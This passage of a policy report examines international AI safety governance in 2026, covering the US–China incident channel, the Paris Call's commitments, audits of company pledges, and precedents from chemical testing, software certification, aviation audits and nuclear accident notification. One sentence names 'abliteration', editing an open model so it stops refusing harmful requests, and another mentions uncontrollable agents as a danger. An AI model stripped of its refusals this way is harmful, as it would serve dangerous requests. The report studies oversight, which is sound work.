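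A warning from a member to its competitors about a dangerous failure in its own model would be more impressive. There is no clear public example of this, although members may have shared such warnings in confidence.

### The US–China channel, May to November 2026

The US–China channel grew out of a narrower plan for a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that Scott Bessent said on 14 May, during the Beijing summit, that the two countries would set up this protocol. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman later confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

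On 20 September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to formalize the dialogue and include an "incident line". The next day, Bessent said the two sides still wanted to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as two of those dangers.

Trump and Xi approved the plan that week. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI". The difference probably matters little, since American officials use the new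 term for AI in general. More importantly, the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not explain what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

Trump also indicated that there would be limits on sharing, telling reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. The two sides could still exchange warnings, which can reveal much less than a model or a detailed test method. But an American official would have good reason to be cautious about describing a weakness in an American model.

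In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious" incidents, The Straits Times reported. He did not define "serious". Before the next summit, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether incidents would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Who should staff it depends on which incidents count, because a Treasury official may be a good person to call about a market crash but would need help from other experts with a stolen model.

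Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a harder case, in which American AI agents get into sensitive Chinese infrastructure by accident. It is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. Elmgren and Koh would keep questions of blame out of the channel, but in LaRoche's case Beijing would first want to know whether the intrusion was deliberate. An early message admitting that the agents were American might still help, especially if it arrived before China had traced them, but China would have to decide whether to believe it.

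Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. None of these accounts mentions progress on the incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open, named the officials who would answer it or defined an incident.

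### Trade officials in charge

China's commerce ministry said He and Bessent would establish the dialogue under the US-China trade consultations they already lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Elmgren and Koh had suggested that diplomats and technical agencies run the channel. The governments could still choose them, because the channel is a separate commitment from the dialogue.

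Having trade negotiators in charge helps because Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and meet often. However, they also negotiate over tariffs, so a trade dispute could disrupt the channel. The talks have survived some strain so far. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met three days later. An accident during a dispute would be a harder test than a friendly summit.

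China and the US also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials would therefore need to know which channel to use if an AI system caused a military accident.

### Companies that don't have to report

Even a well-designed channel can carry only what the two governments know. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, think this is the more urgent problem. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, they write that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two federal bills they discuss, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. A White House agreement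 on superintelligence commits its participants to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to notifying a regulator. A government task force is developing ways to report incidents but has no regulatory powers.

Some states have their own laws. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Even the shorter deadline could be too slow for an attack that spreads in minutes, and the state would still have to pass the information to whoever is responsible for contacting Beijing.

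In China, by contrast, the government has broad authority over technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and some lack technical expertise. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records. Lee and Hedlin recommend that the internet regulator define how companies should report, while technical bodies develop the tests.

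Elmgren and Koh would open a channel anyway, because waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long and a channel would cost little to set up. This is a good reason to appoint contacts and agree on a message format now, but a weaker reason to rely on the channel, because a government that hears nothing may assume that nothing has happened when the other government hasn't been told about an incident. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor information at home could cause confusion, and want both countries to improve domestic reporting at the same time. Lee and Hedlin also support the channel, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the channel or domestic reporting deserves more attention.

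### What the Paris Call requires

On 9 November, ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration with commitments from governments and companies, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The table lists the main commitments from the full text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

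| Who | Commitment | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | It would build on existing frameworks |
| All signatories | Publish test findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All signatories | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
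| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Developers | Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| Developers | Have a way to shut down models, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Policymakers | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | They only "recognize the need" for this |
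| Policymakers | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Concerns must be about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds |
| All signatories | Share timely information on serious incidents and warning signs | They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements |

The qualification on independent testing matters most for research access. Anthropic signed the declaration about two months after it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It could withhold another model and argue that access was inappropriate or inconsistent with its existing arrangements, without clearly breaking its promise.

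The promise of "strict compliance" sounds much firmer, but its force depends on each country's standards. European authorities can cite the AI Act. In a country with no safety standards for frontier models, a developer would have nothing to comply with unless the authorities recognised somebody else's standard.

The shutdown commitment is more specific and usefully covers unreleased models, but a company can't shut down copies of an open model on other people's computers. Developers acknowledge the related problem of "abliteration", which means editing an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they don't promise a particular solution.

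The signatories declare themselves committed to sharing information and giving early warning about incidents, but the detailed wording is weaker. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover, and nobody has to send a warning within a set time. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency's summary described commitments to strengthen incident notification and clarify liability, whereas the signatories had only recognised that these were valuable or necessary.

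The declaration has no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check whether signatories keep their promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped organise the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Limits would have made it a different kind of instrument, probably with fewer signatories. But the governments could have set a date for opening the repository, or asked each developer for an annual progress report, without limiting anyone's models.

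### Who signed in Paris

The published lists of signatories differ. On 9 November, dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. On 10 November, Stanciuc named the same six countries and also listed ten companies. That day, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

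The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders took part in the meeting. The ministry may have listed participants as signatories, or the extra three may have signed after France drew up its list. Britain's position matters most because it coordinates the Network and has the best-funded institute in it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both company lists. Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. Neither had China or the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting. dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants.

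OpenAI and Anthropic published information about their models' risks and gave outside evaluators access before they signed the Paris Call. Crediting the Call with these practices would mistake a selection effect for a result of signing. The public repository would be better evidence of an effect, especially if companies used it to publish unflattering results in a form that outsiders could compare.

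### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 had already tried to get companies to report on themselves. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for developers that follow the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The questions cover how developers identify and manage risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. They also cover transparency, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

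Twenty organisations took part in the first round of the questionnaire in 2025. They included most of the leading American companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several large Japanese companies, such as NEC and SoftBank, and some much smaller firms. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part, and outsiders had the most questions about some of these companies.

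The OECD's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025) analysed organisations' answers, which described various ways to find risks, including technical tests and deliberate attacks on their own models. Technical methods for identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still uncommon outside some large companies. These findings give smaller developers some idea of what others do. They are less useful for checking compliance, because two companies can both report attacking their own models even if one spends an afternoon on it and the other spends months.

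### Scoring companies against their promises

Independent researchers have tried to make such comparisons. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had met them (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

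OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These low scores suggest that the public could not check the promise. They do not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected, because a company may have good security and say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Some of the sixteen also had much less to do with frontier models than OpenAI did.

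The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to track because they called for a published document and set a deadline. The signatories, eventually twenty companies, promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks that would define when a risk becomes intolerable. The original signatories had until the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to do so. By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies.

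Not all twelve frameworks can be attributed to the pledge, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit began. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days or so of February 2025, just before the deadline. They might eventually have done so without the pledge, but the timing suggests that the pledge and its deadline made a difference. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary AI pledge has changed what companies do. The Paris Call has no comparable deadline.

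A published framework can still be vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of them for each criterion would have scored 52%.

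Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specify which model abilities would make them pause development. A numerical risk limit is a demanding standard, since nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much precision. The companies also never agreed to all 65 criteria, so a low score does not by itself show that they broke a promise. But the missing thresholds are closely related to what they promised in Seoul, and without them an outsider would struggle to tell when a company had ignored its own framework.

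All these audits depend on what companies publish. A company can raise its score by describing its procedures more fully, even if its staff don't follow them, and a careful but secretive company will score poorly. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. Verifying the security of model weights would probably require an inspector who can see confidential evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the details.

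## Shared testing in chemicals, software security and aviation

Inspectors in the chemical industry already enter private laboratories, read confidential study records and tell other governments whether the laboratories follow agreed rules. Because of these inspections, regulators in one country can rely on a safety test from another without repeating it.

### Chemical tests that count in 45 countries

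About 1,000 new chemicals come onto the market each year, according to the OECD. A company that wants to sell a new chemical in ten countries has to satisfy ten regulators that the chemical won't, for example, poison fish or burn workers' skin. If each regulator accepted only tests done in its own country, the company would pay for the same study ten times and laboratories would use many more animals.

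The OECD's members addressed this problem in 1981 with a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). It obliges each member to accept safety data from another member's laboratories if those laboratories followed two sets of OECD rules. The Test Guidelines specify how to run each kind of test, including details such as how long to expose fish to a chemical. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives any study, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what its staff did.

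Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new solvent in Germany. A laboratory in Japan tests it by the OECD method, and Japanese inspectors check the laboratory and audit some of its studies. The company then sends the results to the German regulator. Under MAD, the regulator can't demand a second test just because the first took place in Japan, but it still draws its own conclusions from the data and decides whether the solvent is safe enough to sell.

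To accept safety tests from Japanese laboratories, Germany also needs a reason to trust the Japanese inspectors who check them. In 1989 the OECD's members agreed on how governments should check laboratories and recognise each other's checks, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). Each country runs its own inspection programme, and inspectors from other countries visit periodically to check whether it meets the common standard.

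Foreign regulators no longer have to accept data from a laboratory that breaks the rules, so the laboratory loses its main selling point and its customers may have to pay to repeat the tests elsewhere. Governments can impose this penalty at almost no cost to themselves and without negotiating it each time.

The OECD opened the system to non-members in 1997. A newcomer must accept members' data while it builds an inspection programme. Members accept the newcomer's data once their inspectors have approved the programme. Seven non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and India, now take part fully alongside the OECD's 38 members.

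The OECD estimates in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* that its work on chemical safety saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Its earlier estimate, in *Cutting Costs in Chemicals Management*, was about €150 million. The OECD sometimes credits MAD alone with the larger figure, although that total includes savings from other joint work. In both cases the OECD was valuing its own programme, but large savings are plausible because companies don't have to repeat expensive studies. The estimates don't show whether the chemicals on sale are any safer.

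### Certificates for secure software

A government that buys a firewall can't easily tell whether it is secure, and a vendor that sells to many governments doesn't want a separate examination for each. The Common Criteria are a shared set of rules for examining the security of IT products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, members accept each other's certificates. About a dozen countries belonged to it in 2000, and about thirty do now. Unlike MAD, the arrangement is not legally binding.

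The vendor first describes the product's security functions and the attacks it should resist. It then hires a licensed laboratory, which examines the product and reports to a national certification body. If that body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that other members recognise.

The certificate usually gives an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as documented. At EAL4, it also studies the detailed design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor has to support the design with formal mathematics. The level shows how closely the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is, so a firewall with modest security claims and an EAL4 certificate may be easier to break into than one with ambitious claims and an EAL2 certificate.

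Some Common Criteria members issue certificates, and others only accept them. To become an issuer, a country needs laboratories and a certification body, and experts from other members follow its trial evaluations before they trust it. A country that only accepts certificates needs none of this. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. This arrangement lets small countries benefit from tests they couldn't afford to run, though they can do little to check them.

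A widely recognised certificate gives a vendor a larger market. atsec (2012), a company that runs these evaluations, explains that the vendor can spread the cost over customers in many countries. If one government wants an evaluation that others don't recognise, that government pays the full cost.

### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. By 2012, according to atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), some had apparently stopped trusting higher-level certificates from certain other members. The company blamed the arrangement's managers for failing to set a common and sufficiently high standard. atsec had a commercial interest in thorough evaluations, but others saw a similar problem. According to slides from the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012), EAL4 might not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as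 for a much larger product.

The arrangement's managers responded with a plan to base recognition on a level that all members could achieve. Their *Vision Statement* proposed that specialists in each type of product write a shared list of requirements and tests, called a collaborative protection profile. Under the new arrangement of September 2014, members recognise certificates based on these profiles, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. They recognise evaluations of other products only up to EAL2, plus an add-on covering how vendors fix flaws.

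Under the old arrangement, members had promised more than their laboratories could deliver. A member that doubted another's work could have asked for a review of that country's scheme, but accusing an ally of lax testing is awkward. Lowering the level for everyone avoided an accusation, but it also made careful members' certificates worth less abroad.

Critics have long complained that evaluations are slow and expensive, and that they reward vendors for good paperwork. A vendor that patches its software every month may have a certificate for a version that users should already have replaced. Soon after the 2014 change, the Common Criteria Users Forum pointed out that the criteria had gone almost ten years without a major review, while technology and evaluation methods had changed a great deal.

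Defenders reply that evaluators also test the product and look for weaknesses, and that design documents can reveal a flaw that outside attacks missed. This is a fair answer for products that change slowly. Smart cards are the best example, because laboratories and manufacturers regularly update a shared collection of attacks on them. The CARDIS slides describe this community as the model for the 2014 reform, and smart cards as one of the few product types that did not need to drop to EAL2. European countries continued to recognise higher levels for smart cards under a separate agreement.

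### From voluntary to compulsory aviation audits

When a Thai airliner lands in Tokyo, Japanese officials usually rely on Thailand's certification of the aircraft and pilots instead of examining the aircraft or testing the pilots themselves. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's certificates if they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members. For half a century, ICAO had no way to check whether governments applied these standards.

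Some members complained about this in 1995, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO began using members' donations to assess countries that volunteered, and it shared each country's results only with that country. It completed 67 assessments in two years and found weak oversight around the world.

The heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits in 1997, ICAO's members agreed the following year, and the programme began in January 1999. ICAO paid for it from its regular budget and required every member to sign the same memorandum without changes. This made the audits easier to accept, since no government could claim that ICAO had singled it out.

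ICAO opened the results to more people in stages.

| Year | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Only the assessed country |
| 1999 | All members could read a summary |
| 2004 | Members agreed to share full reports with each other and a summary with the public |
| 2007 | Members could also see any unresolved "significant safety concern" at once |
| 2010 | Members told ICAO's Council to find a way to publish these concerns |

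Publication was partial because each country chose whether to publish a one-page chart or its full report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). All members had agreed to publish at least the chart by mid-2008. Australia had voluntarily published its entire confidential report from 1999 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007).

Before an audit, the country submits information about its aviation system. The auditors then work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, on topics such as the country's laws, inspector training and pilot licensing. ICAO calculates the score by dividing the number of satisfactory answers by the number of questions that apply. If 700 questions apply to a country and it satisfies the auditors on 490, it scores 70%. The country then proposes corrections, which ICAO later checks by reviewing documents or visiting again.

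ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a government creates an immediate risk by allowing, for example, an airline that doesn't meet minimum standards to keep flying. It can also declare one when a country fails to answer a formal request for information about a sufficiently serious matter.

The audits examine the regulator and don't directly test airlines. Canada's transport department and airlines pointed this out when the country's score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64 in its 2023 audit, and said that flying in Canada was still among the safest in the world (AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*). They may well be right, but foreign governments rely on Canadian oversight when they accept a Canadian certificate.

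### What 25 years of audits achieved

According to ICAO (2025), ICAO had audited 187 countries by the end of 2024, and their average score was 67.71%. Six countries, including Russia, Ecuador and Zimbabwe, had nine unresolved significant safety concerns between them.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares 159 countries' scores in 2014 and 2024. The average rose from about 62% to 69%. In repeat audits over the decade, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. But from 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so the total gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

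Governments have also improved their rules and staffing more than their day-to-day supervision. Over the decade, scores for laws, regulations, organisation, trained staff and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for monitoring the industry rose by 4.5 and those for resolving safety problems by 2. The managerial school could attribute this to a shortage of inspectors, since trained staff is still one of the weakest areas. The pattern also resembles what critics of the Common Criteria describe, because a country can raise its score considerably by writing better rules.

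Fatal accidents have fallen since the 1990s even though air traffic has grown. ICAO calculates that there have been far fewer than there would have been at the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. But aircraft technology also improved in those years, and ICAO credits the audits as only one of several causes.

Countries can't refuse an audit, but they can delay it. They postponed ten safety activities between 2022 and 2024. In ICAO's separate programme of security audits, they asked to postpone about 30% of audits. Late requests often left ICAO without enough time to prepare another country's audit, so it did fewer audits overall. ICAO now tells all members which countries have postponed and why, and it can eventually treat a delay as a safety concern.

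### How the United States and the EU supply the penalty

ICAO can't fine a country or ground its airlines. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), explain that ICAO relies on member states to act against each other. The states with the largest markets do most of this.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign aviation regulators in 1992, after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. It uses the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards but usually sends its own team to do the assessment, which takes about a week. A country that meets all eight elements of the standards is in Category 1, and one that fails any of them is in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights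 under their own codes, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

The American ratings began several years before ICAO's audits. Governments had seen the United States judge foreign regulators on its own, which gave them good reason to want an international audit with the same questions for every country, though it isn't clear how much this influenced them.

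Thailand shows how the two systems work together. In 2015 ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines, and the FAA then moved the country to Category 2. Thailand introduced a new certification system and made all its international airlines reapply under it. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, although Thailand had yet to resolve 463 of the original 572 audit findings, according to its regulator, CAAT. The FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

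Thai Airways had ended its loss-making flights to the United States shortly before the downgrade, according to ch-aviation, so the American rating had less direct effect than it might have. But The Nation reported in *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights* that other countries, such as South Korea, also consult FAA ratings when deciding whether to let an airline expand. Thailand therefore had reasons to improve even without American routes to protect.

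The EU goes further and can ban every airline from a country whose regulator it considers inadequate. In June 2026 its list had 154 banned airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with poor oversight and 22 from Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Passengers add to the pressure, as only 8% of Europeans say they would book a flight with a listed airline, though only half had heard of the list, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

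The Commission says countries tend to improve their oversight when they risk being listed. This is plausible, but the penalty doesn't always work quickly. Airlines from Kyrgyzstan came off the list in June 2026 after about twenty years. A poor country may want to comply but struggle to pay enough qualified inspectors, especially when its airlines are losing business.

### What made recognition possible

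The table compares these histories with the position of frontier models.

| Condition | Chemicals | Software security | Aviation | Frontier models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable test methods | Yes | For some product types | Yes, for auditing regulators | Only for simple tests |
| Accredited testers | Yes, with inspections and peer visits | Yes, but of uneven quality | Yes, ICAO trains and selects auditors | No common scheme |
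| Commercial reward for joining | Large | Moderate | Large | Small |
| Outside penalty | Regulators can reject the data | Buyers can ignore the certificate | US and EU restrictions on airlines | EU fines for companies, but nothing for a lax institute |

A solvent is the same substance wherever it is tested, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, and Korea and Singapore got very different results even when they tested the same agents. If governments agreed now to recognise each other's tests of agents, they would probably repeat the mistake of the early Common Criteria and later have to withdraw that recognition.

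They could begin with simpler tests and add others as the methods improved. The OECD has taken this approach with nanomaterials, extremely small particles that don't always suit the usual chemical tests. As it adapts its guidelines to them, more of the data fall under MAD. The smart-card community is a useful model for tests of hacking ability, because the attacks in such tests need constant updating. But its members are companies and laboratories that already trust each other with attack methods, and that trust would be much harder to build between Washington and Beijing.

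No international scheme appears to exist for accrediting organisations that test frontier models, or for checking whether they follow the Network's guidance. This is probably the easiest gap to fill. Staff from the Canadian institute could spend a week watching the Korean institute test a model that anyone can download, then publish a short assessment of the institute's testing methods. Such visits wouldn't expose any company's secrets, but they would be less informative about the American institute's most sensitive work, which may take place in classified facilities.

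The weak commercial reward is a more serious obstacle. MAD saves companies money because governments demand chemical tests anyway. In most countries, a developer can release a frontier model without any government test, so it gains little when a second country agrees to accept the first country's result. If several large markets made testing compulsory, developers would have a strong interest in one test that was accepted everywhere. The history of chemicals suggests that it may be easier to introduce legal duties first and recognition later, the reverse of the order that many supporters of voluntary testing expect.

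*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. An AI network could similarly offer testing software, training or computing time as a further reward to countries that let others inspect their institutes. This would appeal most to countries with small institutes, and least to those where the leading developers are based.

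Those developers are also why the aviation penalty would be hard to copy. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed four entries in Category 2 as of April 2025: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states. All but Russia have far more to lose from a dispute over air routes than the United States does. In AI, the United States is a huge market and the main supplier. If a European government decided that American testing was inadequate and blocked American models, its companies would lose access to some of the best AI available.

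The EU may still have enough customers to make a large developer comply with EU rules, but a fine on Anthropic or OpenAI would punish a company for withholding information or access. An aviation downgrade punishes all of a country's airlines for its regulator's failures, and no government has a comparable way to make another country's AI institute do its job properly.

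## Incident notification and information exchange in nuclear safety, health, arms control and tax

A government that ought to warn its neighbours about an accident has to act within hours, before it has all the facts and often at some embarrassment to itself, whereas inspectors can arrange a visit to a chemical laboratory weeks ahead. Most states have accepted a duty to give such warnings about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Many also exchange yearly reports on biological research and foreigners' bank accounts. The United States and China have had emergency telephone lines since the late 1990s.

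### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, dust on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Until then, the world outside the Soviet Union had not known about the reactor accident at Chernobyl two days earlier, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. Forsmark's managers evacuated about 800 people, while Swedish and Finnish authorities found raised radiation elsewhere and traced the wind back to the east. The Soviet Union confirmed the accident late that night, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*.

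Legal experts from 56 countries met in Vienna under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and finished two agreements within four months of the Chernobyl accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986. It came into force a month later because only three states had to consent.

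Leaving out nuclear weapons made it easier for the negotiators to agree quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that many governments objected, so the five states that then had nuclear weapons pledged separately to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed in November that China would report such accidents "on a voluntary basis".

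The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state that has an accident to tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and type of radioactive material, the weather, and its own protective measures. The IAEA passes the warning on. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

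The country where the accident happens has considerable discretion. The duty to notify applies only if radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, and the Convention does not specify how much radiation is significant or who decides. For smaller accidents, states "may" notify. Where notification is required, it must be made "forthwith", but the Convention sets no limit in hours. A state can also refuse arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins, as Bulgaria did on the day the Convention opened for signature, according to declarations published by the IAEA.

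The convention is widely adopted. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Four of the parties are international organisations.

The notification system works less well than that number suggests. The IAEA regularly sends test messages to the contact points, and only 42% confirmed receipt in 2024, down from 51% the year before, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Participation in most of its larger exercises was high, so some of the contact points that didn't reply may respond better when they expect a drill, but a real accident would come without notice. The IAEA also learned of 178 real or suspected events in 2024. It doesn't separate those that governments reported from those it discovered through news stories and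 earthquake alerts, so the total is weak evidence of compliance.

A contact point can also fail in a crisis. After military strikes on Iran began in early 2026, the IAEA's emergency centre tried to reach the Iranian nuclear regulator. On 2 March the agency's head told its board that there had been no response so far (IAEA (2026)). The agency knew from monitoring networks, not from Iran, that radiation in neighbouring countries was normal.

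### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel, but no government had issued a warning. The IAEA's emergency centre asked the European networks for their measurements, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. It sent the data to governments through a closed system on 13 October, in a document that later leaked, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency also asked 43 countries in the region about any event that might explain the ruthenium, and none reported one.

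Several European regulators and technical institutes independently used computer models of the weather to trace the ruthenium-106 back to its source. The most plausible source was between the Volga and the Urals, according to ENSREG's *2017*, an account by the European group of nuclear safety regulators. The Mayak plant, which reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, is in the southern Urals. In November, Russia's weather service said a station near Mayak had recorded 986 times the usual level of ruthenium-106, but the state nuclear company Rosatom denied any incident (*Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017)). In December, officials repeated the denial on behalf of a commission that included Rosatom, which owns Mayak, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Is the Source of Radioactive Cloud Over Europe* (2017).

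A Russian research institute then invited foreign scientists to join an inquiry, which met twice in 2018 without agreeing on a source. The European regulators asked to take measurements on site, but according to ENSREG the request "did not receive a positive answer".

Better evidence came from an air filter in Vienna. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) measured the stable forms of ruthenium on the filter, whose proportions depend on the kind of reactor that produced them. The proportions matched spent fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses, from a type of Russian-designed civilian power reactor, and did not fit the production of plutonium for weapons. This was probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing. Hopp and colleagues think Mayak is the most likely source, but no country has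 accepted responsibility.

It is less certain that Russia broke the Convention, because concentrations over Europe were very low and Moscow could have argued that they had no safety significance for other countries. It never had to make that argument, because it denied the accident altogether. A question tabled in the European Parliament (2017) was based on the assumption that some country had broken the Convention, since none had notified the IAEA despite the duty to do so. A voluntary notice would have been easy to send and would have spared other governments weeks of investigation during which they could not rule out something worse.

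### Disease outbreaks

Under the World Health Organization's old rules, governments had to report only a few named diseases, which by the end were just cholera, plague and yellow fever. The list did not cover new diseases such as SARS, which spread from southern China in late 2002. China did not officially report its outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation.

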